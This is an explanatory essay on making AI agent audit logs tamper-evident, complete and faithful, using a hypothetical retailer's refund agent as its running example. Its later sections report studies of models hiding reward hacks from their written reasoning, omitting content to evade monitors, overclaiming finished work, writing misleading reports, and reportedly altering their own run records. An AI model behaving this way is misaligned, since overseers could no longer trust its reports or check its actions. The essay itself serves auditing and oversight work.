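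An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time, not when the event took place. If approver 3 approves the payment the morning after it was made and the software enters "14:05 yesterday", the record will still get a valid anchor. The auditor can see only that the approval first appeared in an anchored batch many hours after the money was sent. Sharif's August revision adds a required field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action, but someone could fill it in falsely. An outside timestamp on the approval would be better evidence if it were earlier than the payment time recorded by the payment service.

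### A four-level scale

Nian and colleagues grade these protections on a scale they call integrity strength:

| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | People can modify entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds each one |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry invalidates the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

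Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed. They place their own Aegis gateway at level 3.

The scale is more useful for describing one system than for ranking two, because it leaves out who could defeat the protection. A level 2 chain that one administrator can rebuild in half a second may offer less protection than a level 1 store that nobody at the retailer can rewrite. The scale also has no level for anchoring, even though the owner of a signed log can still fork it by signing both versions.

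Protection at any level has limited value if it is added late. Nian and colleagues note that if the retailer starts signing records in June, the signatures can't show that nobody altered the March records before then.

### What the Flight Recorder's tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder one layer at a time and measured each version on simulated agent activity. For the tamper tests, they used a log of 10,000 events and tried each attack at ten positions, including the last two.

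| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight-field format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

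The times and sizes are totals. The full system adds 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with plain logging. The slowest one per cent of events take around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds a tree and signs an anchor every hundredth event.

If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily refunds produced ten events, the log would grow by about 51 megabytes a day. Anchoring those 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 for the same events on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and then assumed a fee level and a currency price, so the real bill would vary.

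The perfect detection rates are unsurprising because they follow largely from the design. Any edit changes a fingerprint, and a verifier with a trusted copy of the original fingerprint will always find the mismatch. A failure in these tests would have pointed to a bug in the code or a broken hash function. The absence of false alarms is also expected, because unaltered data in a fixed format always produces the same fingerprint.

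Even the 90% detection rate mostly reflects which ten positions were tested. A chain can't detect a change to the final record, because no later record links to it, and the final record was one of the ten. If all 10,000 positions had been tested, the chain would have missed only that one. The result also implies that the simulated attacker did not rebuild the later links. The employee with the $720 would rebuild them, and a chain with no outside copy would then detect nothing.

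### Unaltered and still false

Suppose a fault makes the harness pay $800 for the lamp but record $80. The false record gets a correct fingerprint, a valid signature and a place in an anchored batch, and it will pass every check for as long as the retailer keeps it. Crosby and Wallach assume that programs behave correctly when they submit events, and they acknowledge that a malicious one could insert garbage. They promise only that nobody can secretly hide or modify an event after it has been correctly inserted.

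Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, separate two questions an outsider might ask about a record, whether it is authentic and whether it existed as claimed. They would answer the first with attestation, which is evidence of what software was running and in what configuration. A transparency log can answer the second. Neither method would show how much the retailer paid for the lamp. Attestation would confirm that the faulty version of the harness was running, but this helps only if someone already knows about the fault.

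Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want every party to keep its own records, so that an auditor could compare the $800 in the payment service's records with the $80 in the harness's. This fails if the payment service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude, and the proposal solves neither problem.

An event that never reaches the recorder leaves no break in the chain either, a gap that Bindschaedler and colleagues leave outside their goals.

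The word "integrity" can hide these gaps. A draft European standard on AI logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from an international security standard. Cryptography can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it was accurate or complete to begin with. Sharif nonetheless lists this standard as one that the Agent Audit Trail addresses, and says that hash chaining meets its requirements for record integrity. If those requirements use the word as the European draft defines it, chaining alone can't meet them. The draft was still open to comment in 2026 and may change.

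Procedures for legitimate deletion can also be used to hide records. When a customer has a legal right to the removal of personal data, Sharif replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and link to the previous record. The tombstone doesn't match the fingerprint stored in the next record, so it includes a copy of the original fingerprint, and verifiers accept the break. An employee with write access could use the same procedure to hide an embarrassing refund. The closing fingerprint for the run would still match, because the draft computes it from the stored links, which don't change. To detect the misuse, the auditor would have to compare the tombstones with customers' requests.

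### Records written after a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey distinguish log entries written before an attacker gains control of the logging machine from those written after. No security measure can protect the later entries, because the attacker controls what the machine writes. A design can at most stop the attacker from reading the earlier entries or changing them undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same distinction.

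Anchoring more often reduces how many earlier entries the attacker can still rewrite. With one event per second and batches of 100, the attacker can rewrite at most the last 100 seconds before the break-in. Batches of 1,000 cost less to anchor, at about $0.23 per 100,000 events, but they extend that period to about 17 minutes. Entries written after the break-in are no more reliable, however often the log is anchored.

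An auditor also has to work out when the break-in happened. The log may not help, because a competent intruder would keep producing ordinary-looking refund records, so the date might have to come from elsewhere, such as a firewall's log. With a dishonest insider, there may be no period when the records were reliable. If an administrator has controlled the harness since its first day, tamper evidence can stop that person from revising old records but not from writing false ones.

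### Write-once storage or an outside anchor

Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine should simply send each entry there as it occurs. A refund workflow usually has such a connection. The retailer could send every record to a write-once store run by people outside the refund team, so the employee who changed $80 to $800 would have altered only one of two copies. Bindschaedler and colleagues agree that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit.

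That arrangement is less convincing to outsiders who suspect the retailer, since the retailer chose the log store and pays for it. If both sides have already agreed on an auditor, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They reserve the public blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust, such as when a supplier's agent asks the retailer's agent for a refund that both companies later deny authorising. They argue for this comparison but did not build or test the alternatives.

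Their claim that a blockchain anchor needs no prior agreement also has limits. They acknowledge that a verifier must still know which blockchain account belongs to the retailer, and that someone must preserve the records. If the retailer loses them, the anchor proves only that a log once existed. Someone must also check the log, because, as Crosby and Wallach note, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines it.

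The fee of $2.30 a day is unlikely to determine whether the retailer uses this protection. For a $64 kettle, the protection probably isn't worth the extra work of managing keys, preserving proofs and finding someone to check them. It makes more sense once other companies' agents can trigger the retailer's payments.

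## Events that never reach the log

If the harness pays a customer $64 twice for the cracked kettle but records only one payment, an outside anchor won't expose the second payment, because tamper evidence protects only records that exist. An auditor can find the second payment in the log only if the log is complete, meaning that it contains every event it should.

Someone has to list the events a log should record before anyone can judge whether it is complete. If a retailer undertook to record only payments, its log can be complete even if it omits every order look-up. Given such a list, completeness is the number of listed events recorded divided by the number that actually happened. The log supplies only the first number. A log with 9,990 payments for one day would look the same whether the workflow made 10,000 payments, which would make it 99.9% complete, or 12,000, which would make it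 about 83% complete.

### Where events drop out

Some events never reach the log because nobody added logging where they happen. Suppose the retailer adds a chat assistant to its phone app to issue refunds, and the developers connect it to the payment service but forget to connect it to the log. The existing records are still accurate, but nothing the assistant does appears in the log. Nian and colleagues suggest scanning code before launch. A scan can flag a tool that has no logging at the point where the agent calls it, but it can't show that the logging will work once the tool is running.

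Retries disappear from the log when developers record only the final result. For example, a harness may request a payment, get no answer within ten seconds, request it again and receive "paid". The auditor then sees one success and has no reason to check whether the first request also went through. Fallbacks, such as a switch to a cheaper model when the usual one is down, can disappear in the same way. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals or hand-overs as separate phases.

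Logging every attempt can make a retry look like a second action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. According to the changelog for its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client whose connection breaks before the reply arrives must resend the request under a new request ID. The log then holds two requests with different IDs and the same content. An auditor can't tell one refund tried twice from two refunds of the same amount unless the developers include their own refund number in each request.

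An agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own prompt. The main agent's log may then contain only the request, such as "check the photograph", and the answer. The subagent may have made ten tool calls to produce that answer, and those calls may be recorded in another log or not at all.

A log may also omit what the harness dropped when it shortened a long prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which automatic summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints users set.

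Rollbacks are even harder to trace. When a harness abandons a failed attempt and returns to an earlier point, the server running the model may keep its saved calculations from the abandoned turns. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Even an accurate log of every prompt would have omitted the cause in those cases.

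Records also get lost between companies. If someone pastes the agent's answer into a supplier's ticketing system without the run identifier, each company holds only part of the trace. Nian and colleagues consider this normal when several parties share work.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much ordinary logs miss by comparing two common kinds with their own format, which adds a record each time content moves, for example into the prompt, into a summary or to a subagent. They simulated 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault. The faults were of six types, such as a constraint lost in a summary or an approval reused after a rollback.

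| Record kept | Faults detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry's AI spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every transfer, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Every transfer, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The low figures are more informative than the high ones, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and also designed the records that catch them, so their own format was likely to do well. The poor results for the other two logs suggest that an accurate list of tool calls can lack most of the evidence about such faults. The fixed checks added a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per transfer. If an attacker steers the agent onto a channel that has no recorder, however, Shah and Kathrotia's format misses it too.

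### Two runs with the same log

Suppose that before every payment, the retailer requires a duplicate check, which looks for an earlier refund on the same order. On Monday the checking service is down, and the harness skips the check and pays $64. On Tuesday the check finds no earlier refund and the harness pays $64, but the recorder drops the entry for the check. Each day's log contains a request, a photograph and a payment, and the two logs differ only in identifiers and times.

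The Monday run broke the rule and the Tuesday run kept it, but nobody can tell which was which from the logs alone.

The phase coverage measure from Nian and colleagues doesn't help, because the auditor must already know whether the check ran to calculate it. Monday's log covers three out of three phases, while Tuesday's covers three out of four. Nian and colleagues suggest that each phase may need explicit start and end markers, but they leave the measurement problem open.

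With markers, the harness writes "duplicate check started" before it calls the service and "duplicate check finished" afterwards. A start without a finish means that the check crashed or that its last record was lost. If both markers are missing, the auditor still can't tell whether the check was skipped or its records were lost. The retailer can reduce this ambiguity by making the harness write "duplicate check skipped" whenever it proceeds without a check. Every sound log must then contain either "finished" or "skipped". Monday's log would show a violation, and Tuesday's would show a recording fault, which the auditor could investigate in the checking service's own log.

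This depends on the harness reaching the line of code that writes "skipped". If a bug makes the harness jump over the whole block, the log again contains neither marker. The auditor would at least know that something was wrong with the run, which they couldn't tell from the original log.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio

When Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarises a file for a user, the audit log should show that Copilot opened the file on that user's behalf. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without such a record. Korman was testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the gap could arise by chance in ordinary use. A user could also cause it deliberately.

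Korman describes the gap as an empty log, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes it as an audit event that lacked the file's name. In either case, an investigator searching for everyone who had opened a particular file would have missed the access.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, a date that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also gives. The company did not assign the fault a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

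According to Microsoft's current documentation, Copilot activity is logged automatically once an organisation enables auditing. Microsoft bills separately, on a pay-as-you-go basis, for records of people's use of other companies' AI applications, and it keeps those records for 180 days. Fixing the logging fault doesn't restore the missing entries, so for the period before the fix, a customer can't treat a file's absence from the log as evidence that Copilot never opened it. Customers who never heard about the fault have no reason to doubt the log for that period.

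Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some of the administrative actions that Microsoft lists as logged. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, created an agent, performed several of the listed actions and waited 24 hours for the records. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that no records appeared for changing the agent's login settings, changing its conversation-logging settings, sharing the agent or publishing it.

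An unlogged change of this sort can keep later events out of the log too. An editor could have removed the login requirement and switched off conversation logging without leaving a record of either change. Strangers could then have used the agent without being recorded, because Microsoft's log of Copilot conversations covers only people who have logged in.

Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the fixes. In November, two of the four events, changes to login settings and changes to logging settings, had stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem, but in March 2026 Datadog still found that the two events appeared only occasionally or not at all. Datadog had also reported a fifth discrepancy. Microsoft replied that this event was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match, which resolved the discrepancy without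 recording anything more.

### Claude Cowork

Cowork is an Anthropic agent that can read, edit and delete files on a user's computer. Anthropic launched it as a research preview in January 2026 and disclosed that, at that stage, its activity appeared in neither Anthropic's audit logs nor its Compliance API, which customers' compliance staff use to retrieve records. *Claude Cowork*, a February 2026 staff guide from Syracuse University, gives this gap as the main reason the university kept Cowork switched off. It quotes Anthropic's advice to customers who need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads".

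The same guide recommended Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an alternative that audit arrangements already covered. But Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later described sessions from both products as part of the gap in its records that the company was closing. The university may have been thinking of administrative events, such as logins, rather than activity within sessions. If so, the guide shows how easily a customer can mistake partial coverage for full coverage.

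Compliance staff can now retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions and of many Claude Code sessions, with prompts, replies, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes this coverage as stable but lists several exclusions:

- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, use a developer's API key or go through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms
- Sessions under an agreement that Anthropic retains no data
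- Activity on the user's computer that never reaches Anthropic
- The model's reasoning, the definitions of its tools, and images

If the retailer handled refunds in Cowork, the transcript would contain at most a placeholder for the customer's photograph of the kettle. Anthropic also cuts each tool input and result to 10,000 bytes unless the reader requests more. For sessions on a user's machine, the FAQ describes the transcript as a record of what Claude was asked to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the ...".

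Harmonic Security's vendor guide, *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), reports that the separate audit log still omitted Cowork activity in September 2026. Customers can also stream Cowork events to their own monitoring tools through OpenTelemetry, but only after an administrator sets a destination. Anthropic warns on its help page that this stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

Customers can create gaps too. If an organisation turns the Compliance API off, Anthropic can't later recover most of the activity from that period. In the Claude Console, its dashboard for developers, Anthropic does record who turned the API off and when, so an auditor knows that a gap exists and where it starts. An organisation also creates a gap if it switches recording on after its staff have begun using the product, and Anthropic's training course advises setting up the records before giving anyone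 access.

### The Model Context Protocol

A company can fully comply with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and still keep no log. This affects many agents, since Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the standard's developer kits above 400 million. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers listed audit trails among the problems that large companies keep running into, and noted that no working group for such companies existed yet.

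The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made tracing easier by fixing the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers from one program to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the retailer's agent, its tool server and the payment service all pass these identifiers on, a developer can see the whole refund as one tree. The proposal behind this change covers only the format of the identifiers when developers choose to send them. It does not require anyone to create or store a trace.

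The same version removed the session identifier that connected a client's requests, so developers who used it to group log entries need a substitute. It also deprecated the protocol's own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry and ordinary program output. The feature will keep working for at least a year.

Five months after the March roadmap, the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that most of their work for large companies had gone into authorisation, which controls who may connect to what. Their five new priorities do not include audit trails. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, 30 September 2026) also credits the protocol with better access control but criticises its lack of built-in tracing and logging standards.

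The maintainers have a reasonable case for the omission. They want to keep the core protocol light for developers who don't need corporate features, and in March they expected most such features to arrive as optional extensions. Until a suitable extension exists, the retailer has to build its own log around MCP, and the standard provides no warning when a tool server records nothing.

### Counters and planted events

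Sequence numbers are a simple way to detect lost records. The harness gives each event the next number, so a log that goes from 41 to 43 is missing one. The harness must assign the number when the event happens, before it tries to save the record. If the database numbers records as they arrive, the sequence will have no gaps even when records are lost on the way. Losing the last few events leaves no gap either, so the closing record of each run should include the total number of events. This method would not detect the forgotten chat assistant, because its events are never numbered.

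A tester can check such places by planting an event, which means performing an action that should leave a record and then looking for the record, as Datadog did in Copilot Studio. The retailer could request test refunds through every channel open to customers, including the app. The first test in the app would reveal that the assistant isn't connected to the log.

Tests can also set an upper limit on the plausible rate of random loss. If the recorder loses 3% of events at random, the chance that 100 test refunds all appear in the log is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A retailer that finds all 100 can therefore be fairly confident that the loss rate is below 3%. At 10,000 refunds a day, a rate just below 3% would still mean almost 300 missing records. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or ten refunds a day, the retailer would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

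The calculation assumes that test refunds are as likely to be missing from the log as real ones. Thousands of routine tests could miss a fault that appears only in particular circumstances, like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Labelling the tests so that no money moves can make faults even harder to detect if the label sends the tests through different code. The tests also have to continue after a repair, because results can go out of date, as Datadog's October check did within a month even though it was correct at the time.

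### Reconciling two records

Copying a log to another system can also lose events. A customer who downloads Anthropic's activity records hour by hour will miss any event that enters the index after its hour has closed. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* therefore recommends overlapping the periods or querying older ones again, then removing duplicates by identifier. The interface supplies no total count or checksum, and Anthropic warns that the volume of activity isn't a test of completeness. The procedure can find events in Anthropic's record that the customer's copy lacks, but it can't verify that the record matches what people did.

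That requires a record from an independent source. At the retailer, the payment service writes its own list of payments, and an auditor can match each one to an entry in the harness's log. The kettle order would show two payments but only one entry. The auditor should also check that each log entry has a payment, since an entry without one suggests a failed payment or a false record. The payment service has no information about the duplicate check, so it can't help with that step.

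Often neither record is complete, but the auditor can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the retailer wants to know how often agents opened customer files in one week. The gateway's log has 900 accesses, the file store's log has 950, and 880 appear in both. Of the 950 accesses in the file store's log, the gateway caught 880, or 92.6%. If the gateway also caught 92.6% of all accesses, then its 900 records are 92.6% of the total:

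N ≈ (900 × 950) / 880 ≈ 972

The two logs together contain 900 + 950 − 880 = 970 different accesses, so the estimate implies that both logs missed about two.

The estimate is reliable only if the gateway catches the same share of the accesses that the file store missed as of those the file store recorded. If an agent on employees' laptops also opened 200 customer files from local copies, which neither the gateway nor the file store records, the true total would be at least 1,170. The three counts would remain 900, 950 and 880, so the estimate would still be 972, with no sign of the error.

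Logs that share a component tend to miss the same events, so comparing them underestimates the total. If the gateway and the file store both send their records through one message queue, an outage in the queue removes the same events from both logs. Perfect agreement between two logs is therefore reassuring only if they were produced separately. If an auditor compares two exports of a single feed and finds the same 900 records in each, the estimated total is exactly 900, however many events the feed left out.

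Poor matching causes the opposite error. If 20 of the 880 shared accesses have different identifiers in the two logs, the auditor finds only 860 matches. The estimate then rises to 994, which includes about 20 accesses that never happened. Retries under new request IDs could easily cause such mismatches.

### What the output alone can reveal

Sometimes no log survives, and the auditor has only the text that a group of agents produced together. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the text to identify which agent wrote each part.

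A language model writes by choosing each token, a word or part of a word, from a list of scored candidates. Under the method, each agent has a secret key that shifts those scores slightly in its own pattern. One word isn't enough to identify the agent, but the pattern becomes detectable over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text, calculates how well each agent's pattern fits, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting pattern changes.

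In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the correct agent. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to the same task, achieved 74% to 84%. Language models using only the wording achieved at most 32%.

Finding the agent that caused a failure proved much harder. The researchers tested three procedures for picking the responsible agent from transcripts of failed runs. On intact transcripts with the hidden signal, the procedures were right in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed the agents' names, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Without the signal it was between 0% and 4.2%. The signal therefore helps, but an auditor who relied on it would still blame the wrong agent more than three times out of four. Even with the signal, the procedures identified the exact faulty step in fewer than 15% of the stripped transcripts.

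The method also requires every agent to use its key from the start, which rules out text from a supplier that never agreed to take part. Heavy rewriting gradually weakens the signal until it is lost, and the paper doesn't address deliberate removal or forgery. The retailer might use the method to find out which of several agents promised a customer $240 in a long email, but not to find the second $64 payment, because a bank transfer contains no text to analyse.

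## Whether the log shows why a decision was made

A complete, unaltered log can record any of three things as the "reason" for a decision. For example, an agent might refuse a customer's request for a $90 refund on a blender that she says arrived cracked. The log's "reason" entry could contain the material the agent worked from (her message, the photograph, her order history and the refund policy), the reasoning the model wrote before it refused, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, for a closing summary or because she complained.

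A recorded reason is faithful if it is the one that produced the action. Suppose a model refuses a refund and the log gives the reason as "the photograph does not show damage". An auditor can open the photograph and check whether this is true. But the order history also shows three earlier refunds, and the model may have refused because of those. The recorded reason would then be unfaithful, even if it were true, sensible and in line with policy.

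### What the inputs and rules can settle

When ordinary code applies a rule, the inputs and the rule show why a decision was made. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and the system blocked a $40 request regardless of the model's judgement. The amount and the limit fully explain the refusal. Neely thinks an agent's own explanation is worth very little in a dispute, and wants companies to record who authorised the agent and within what limits.

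That advice works for the retailer's $100 threshold, but less well for the 9,000 smaller requests a day that a model decides by judgement. For those requests, the inputs can rule out a reason. If the order history never reached the model, the earlier refunds can't have caused the refusal. The blender prompt contained both the history and the photograph, so the inputs alone don't show what caused the refusal.

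### Tests with planted hints

Researchers test faithfulness by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model's written reasoning, usually called the chain of thought, mentions its influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading cues, such as attributing an answer to an authority. Models followed cues that their chain of thought never mentioned. In 2025, Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and found that they also often used a hint without mentioning it.

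*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical experiment. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an extra line at the top saying that a Stanford professor favours option B, where B is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

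The same paper argues that, contrary to the usual conclusion, reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that searching the text for the hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence it. With the blender, the model might consider the photograph at length, then let the order history settle a close decision. If its text described only the photograph, it would be accurate but incomplete. This is a fair objection to calling the model dishonest, but it doesn't help the auditor much, because the text would still omit what decided the case.

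The retailer can't assume that a faithfulness rate from a published test applies to its own workflow. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work that found faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One comparison found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions.

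### How training can remove reasons from the text

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", which are ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results.

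Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who searched the reasoning for those words would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

Google compared this with a similar run after it had removed the reasoning from view. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused their absence in the other one. Both results come from small-scale work, and the run was not used for any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in the models that companies buy.

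Training can make a model's reasoning misdescribe its shortcuts even without a penalty aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that trained open models with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model close to its earlier version. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

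Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that rewards can distort an agent's reasoning even if nobody grades it. If an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule, and a monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 30 points, breaking the rule earns an average of 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points more than keeping it. Training then favours the violation, and Baum argues that it can also favour motivated reasoning. An agent rewarded for keeping refund costs down might learn to find fault with photographs, and its written reasons would look like careful inspection. Baum's analysis of incentives shows that this could happen, but not how often it does.

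### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Its December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

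Monitorability is broader than faithfulness. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For example, a reviewer could catch a false refund from the payment record even if the model's reasoning were made up.

A log of a model's written reasoning can't contain steps that the model never wrote down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

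The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute says this finding applies only to models explicitly told to omit content, and it has no figures on how common such omissions are in ordinary use.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A refund decision takes very little reasoning. A model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning has little need to write it out when refusing a $90 refund for a blender, so written reasoning offers the retailer weak protection.

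### Agents' accounts of their finished work

A later explanation is easier to test when it is about actions, because the log records them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. They counted a file as touched if the agent received even one line unique to it. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, so lack of space can't explain why the agents skipped some.

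Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its final response that the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

Reports from real work look somewhat better but still poor. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the session records and found that 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back after a restart because the agent's code discarded any command that began with a comment,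 and every command did.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them. Another category, faulty technical explanations, is more relevant to why something happened. Their detector checks each claim in a report against the earlier records. It scored 93% on a measure that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points above a model simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

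At the retailer, a detector like this could catch the claim "I opened the photograph" when no such call appears in the log. It couldn't check "I refused because of the photograph", because the log contains nothing to compare that claim with. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) has the same limit. It evaluates narratives of an agent's run, partly by having people compare them with the original trace, but a narrative can match every event in the trace and still name the wrong cause.

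Short reports also leave out most of the work. In the sessions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined, agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its stated plan, its report made the work look closer to the plan than it was, and larger departures were distorted more. The retailer's agent might plan to check the photograph, skip the check because the image fails to load, and then report its refusal as if it had done the check.

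*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false claim of completion as a mismatch between the report and the recorded run, without treating it as evidence of intentional deception. Smyth and colleagues also avoid judging intent. That seems right for an audit, which can establish the mismatch but usually not the reason for it. In a starker case, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done.

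### Whether to log the reasoning at all

Some designers keep reasoning text out of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because it is unstable, sensitive and sometimes off limits under a provider's contract.

The argument for keeping a model's written reasoning in the log is that it often reveals problems. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, describes a reasoning model that was supposed to repair a small code repository but gamed the task, which its written reasoning revealed. More recently, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records and weaken internal monitoring, and their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases. At the end of Google's distorted training run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts.

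These positions conflict less than they seem to. Instability is a serious defect in a field that software has to search and compare for years, but it matters less in text that an investigator reads once, after a complaint. Limiting access can partly address sensitivity. Bindschaedler and colleagues' own recorder can encrypt each event's contents under a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. Reasoning text could be encrypted the same way. The contractual objection is different, because a retailer whose provider forbids logging has to change provider or go without.

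If the retailer keeps the model's reasoning text, it should label it as what the model wrote before acting, not as the "reason for refusal". If the text mentions the three earlier refunds, an auditor can investigate whether they affected the decision, but they may have affected it even if the text doesn't mention them.

The retailer can also spoil this evidence itself. A manager who dislikes seeing customers' histories in the reasoning might instruct the model never to mention them. UK AISI's tests suggest that a recent model could comply. The model might still use the histories, but the log would no longer contain the only text that revealed it.

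### Rerunning a refused refund

The auditor can rerun the decision with one input changed, rather than ask the model why it refused. This applies the planted-hint test to a real case. The auditor needs the prompt that the harness sent, the stored results of each tool call and the exact version of the model. The harness should replay the stored results because the live order record may have changed since the decision. The harness must also have no connection to the payment service during the rerun.

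Say the auditor runs three versions of the blender request 50 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the request | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 |
| Three earlier refunds removed | 20 |
| Photograph replaced by one with an obvious crack | 40 |

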